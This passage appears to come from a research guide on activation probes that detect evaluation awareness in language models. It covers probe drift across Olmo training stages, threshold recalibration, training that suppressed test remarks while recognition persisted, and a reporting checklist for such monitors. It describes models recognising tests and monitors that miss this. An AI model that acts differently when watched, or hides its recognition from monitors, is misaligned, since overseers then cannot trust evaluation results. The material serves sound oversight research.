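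A probe used to follow one model through training may not keep measuring the same thing. Heidari and colleagues built the same probe at four stages of training for two Olmo models. Between the base model and the first round of fine-tuning, the probe's direction changed substantially, with a cosine of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. After that it barely changed, with cosines of at least 0.998. A probe built on the base model would therefore work poorly at the later stages, but the direction found after the first round of fine-tuning could probably be reused.

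The threshold may still need to change. In the larger Olmo model, the share of outputs with any sign of verbalised awareness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% at the last stage, although the direction barely changed. Steering along that direction also had a stronger effect at each successive stage. A developer should rescore a fixed set of labelled prompts at every checkpoint and recalibrate. The graded estimates then show the trend, and an alarm with a preset limit can trigger an investigation.

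Training can suppress a model's remarks about testing, so they are a poor substitute for these scores. Donnelly and colleagues trained their model to stop making such remarks. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the share of outputs that mentioned a test question fell from 43% to 20%, but the symbol that marks recognition appeared in 99.9% of outputs. Someone who followed only the remarks would have concluded that recognition had halved, although the symbol is itself a product of training.

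### What a report should state

OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations asks evaluators to explain how they checked for effects that could make a result invalid, such as refusals and exploited shortcuts. Evaluators should do the same for evaluation awareness. Gao proposes a stricter standard for probes, in which the evidence required depends on the claim. If a probe ranks unseen cases well, that is enough to show that activations contain a signal. To be considered useful, the probe must beat a monitor that reads the same text. A valid alarm also needs an independently fixed threshold with measured error rates and stated costs. None of Gao's four settings met the standard for a valid alarm.

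The comparison with a text monitor is easy to leave out, but readers need it to tell how much a probe contributes. For high-stakes requests, with false alarms limited to 5%, Gao's text monitor had a hit rate of 38%, and adding activations raised it to 64%.

The checklist below covers what a reader needs to judge a monitor for evaluation awareness. The report should note any item that nobody has measured.

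| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target | What counts as positive (a test, recognition of a test, or changed behaviour) and where the labels came from |
| Unit and timing | Whether one case is a token, a turn or a transcript, and whether the probe reads it before the model starts to write |
| Probe and layer | The prompts that define the direction, how the builder chose the layer, and how much scores change with other wordings |
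| Score distribution | Histograms of raw scores within scenarios, the verdict (graded, two-state or undetermined), and the smallest separation the test could detect |
| Threshold | Its value, the date someone fixed it, the data and costs behind it, and the action that follows an alarm |
| Error rates | Hit and false alarm rates with intervals and the number of independent cases, for example 57% (47% to 67%) from 100 positive transcripts |
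| Base rate | The share of positives in the calibration data and the plausible range in use |
| Behavioural curve | The rate of each behaviour of interest across the range of scores, with the number of scenarios and runs behind it |
| Comparison | What a monitor that reads only the text achieves at the same false alarm rate |
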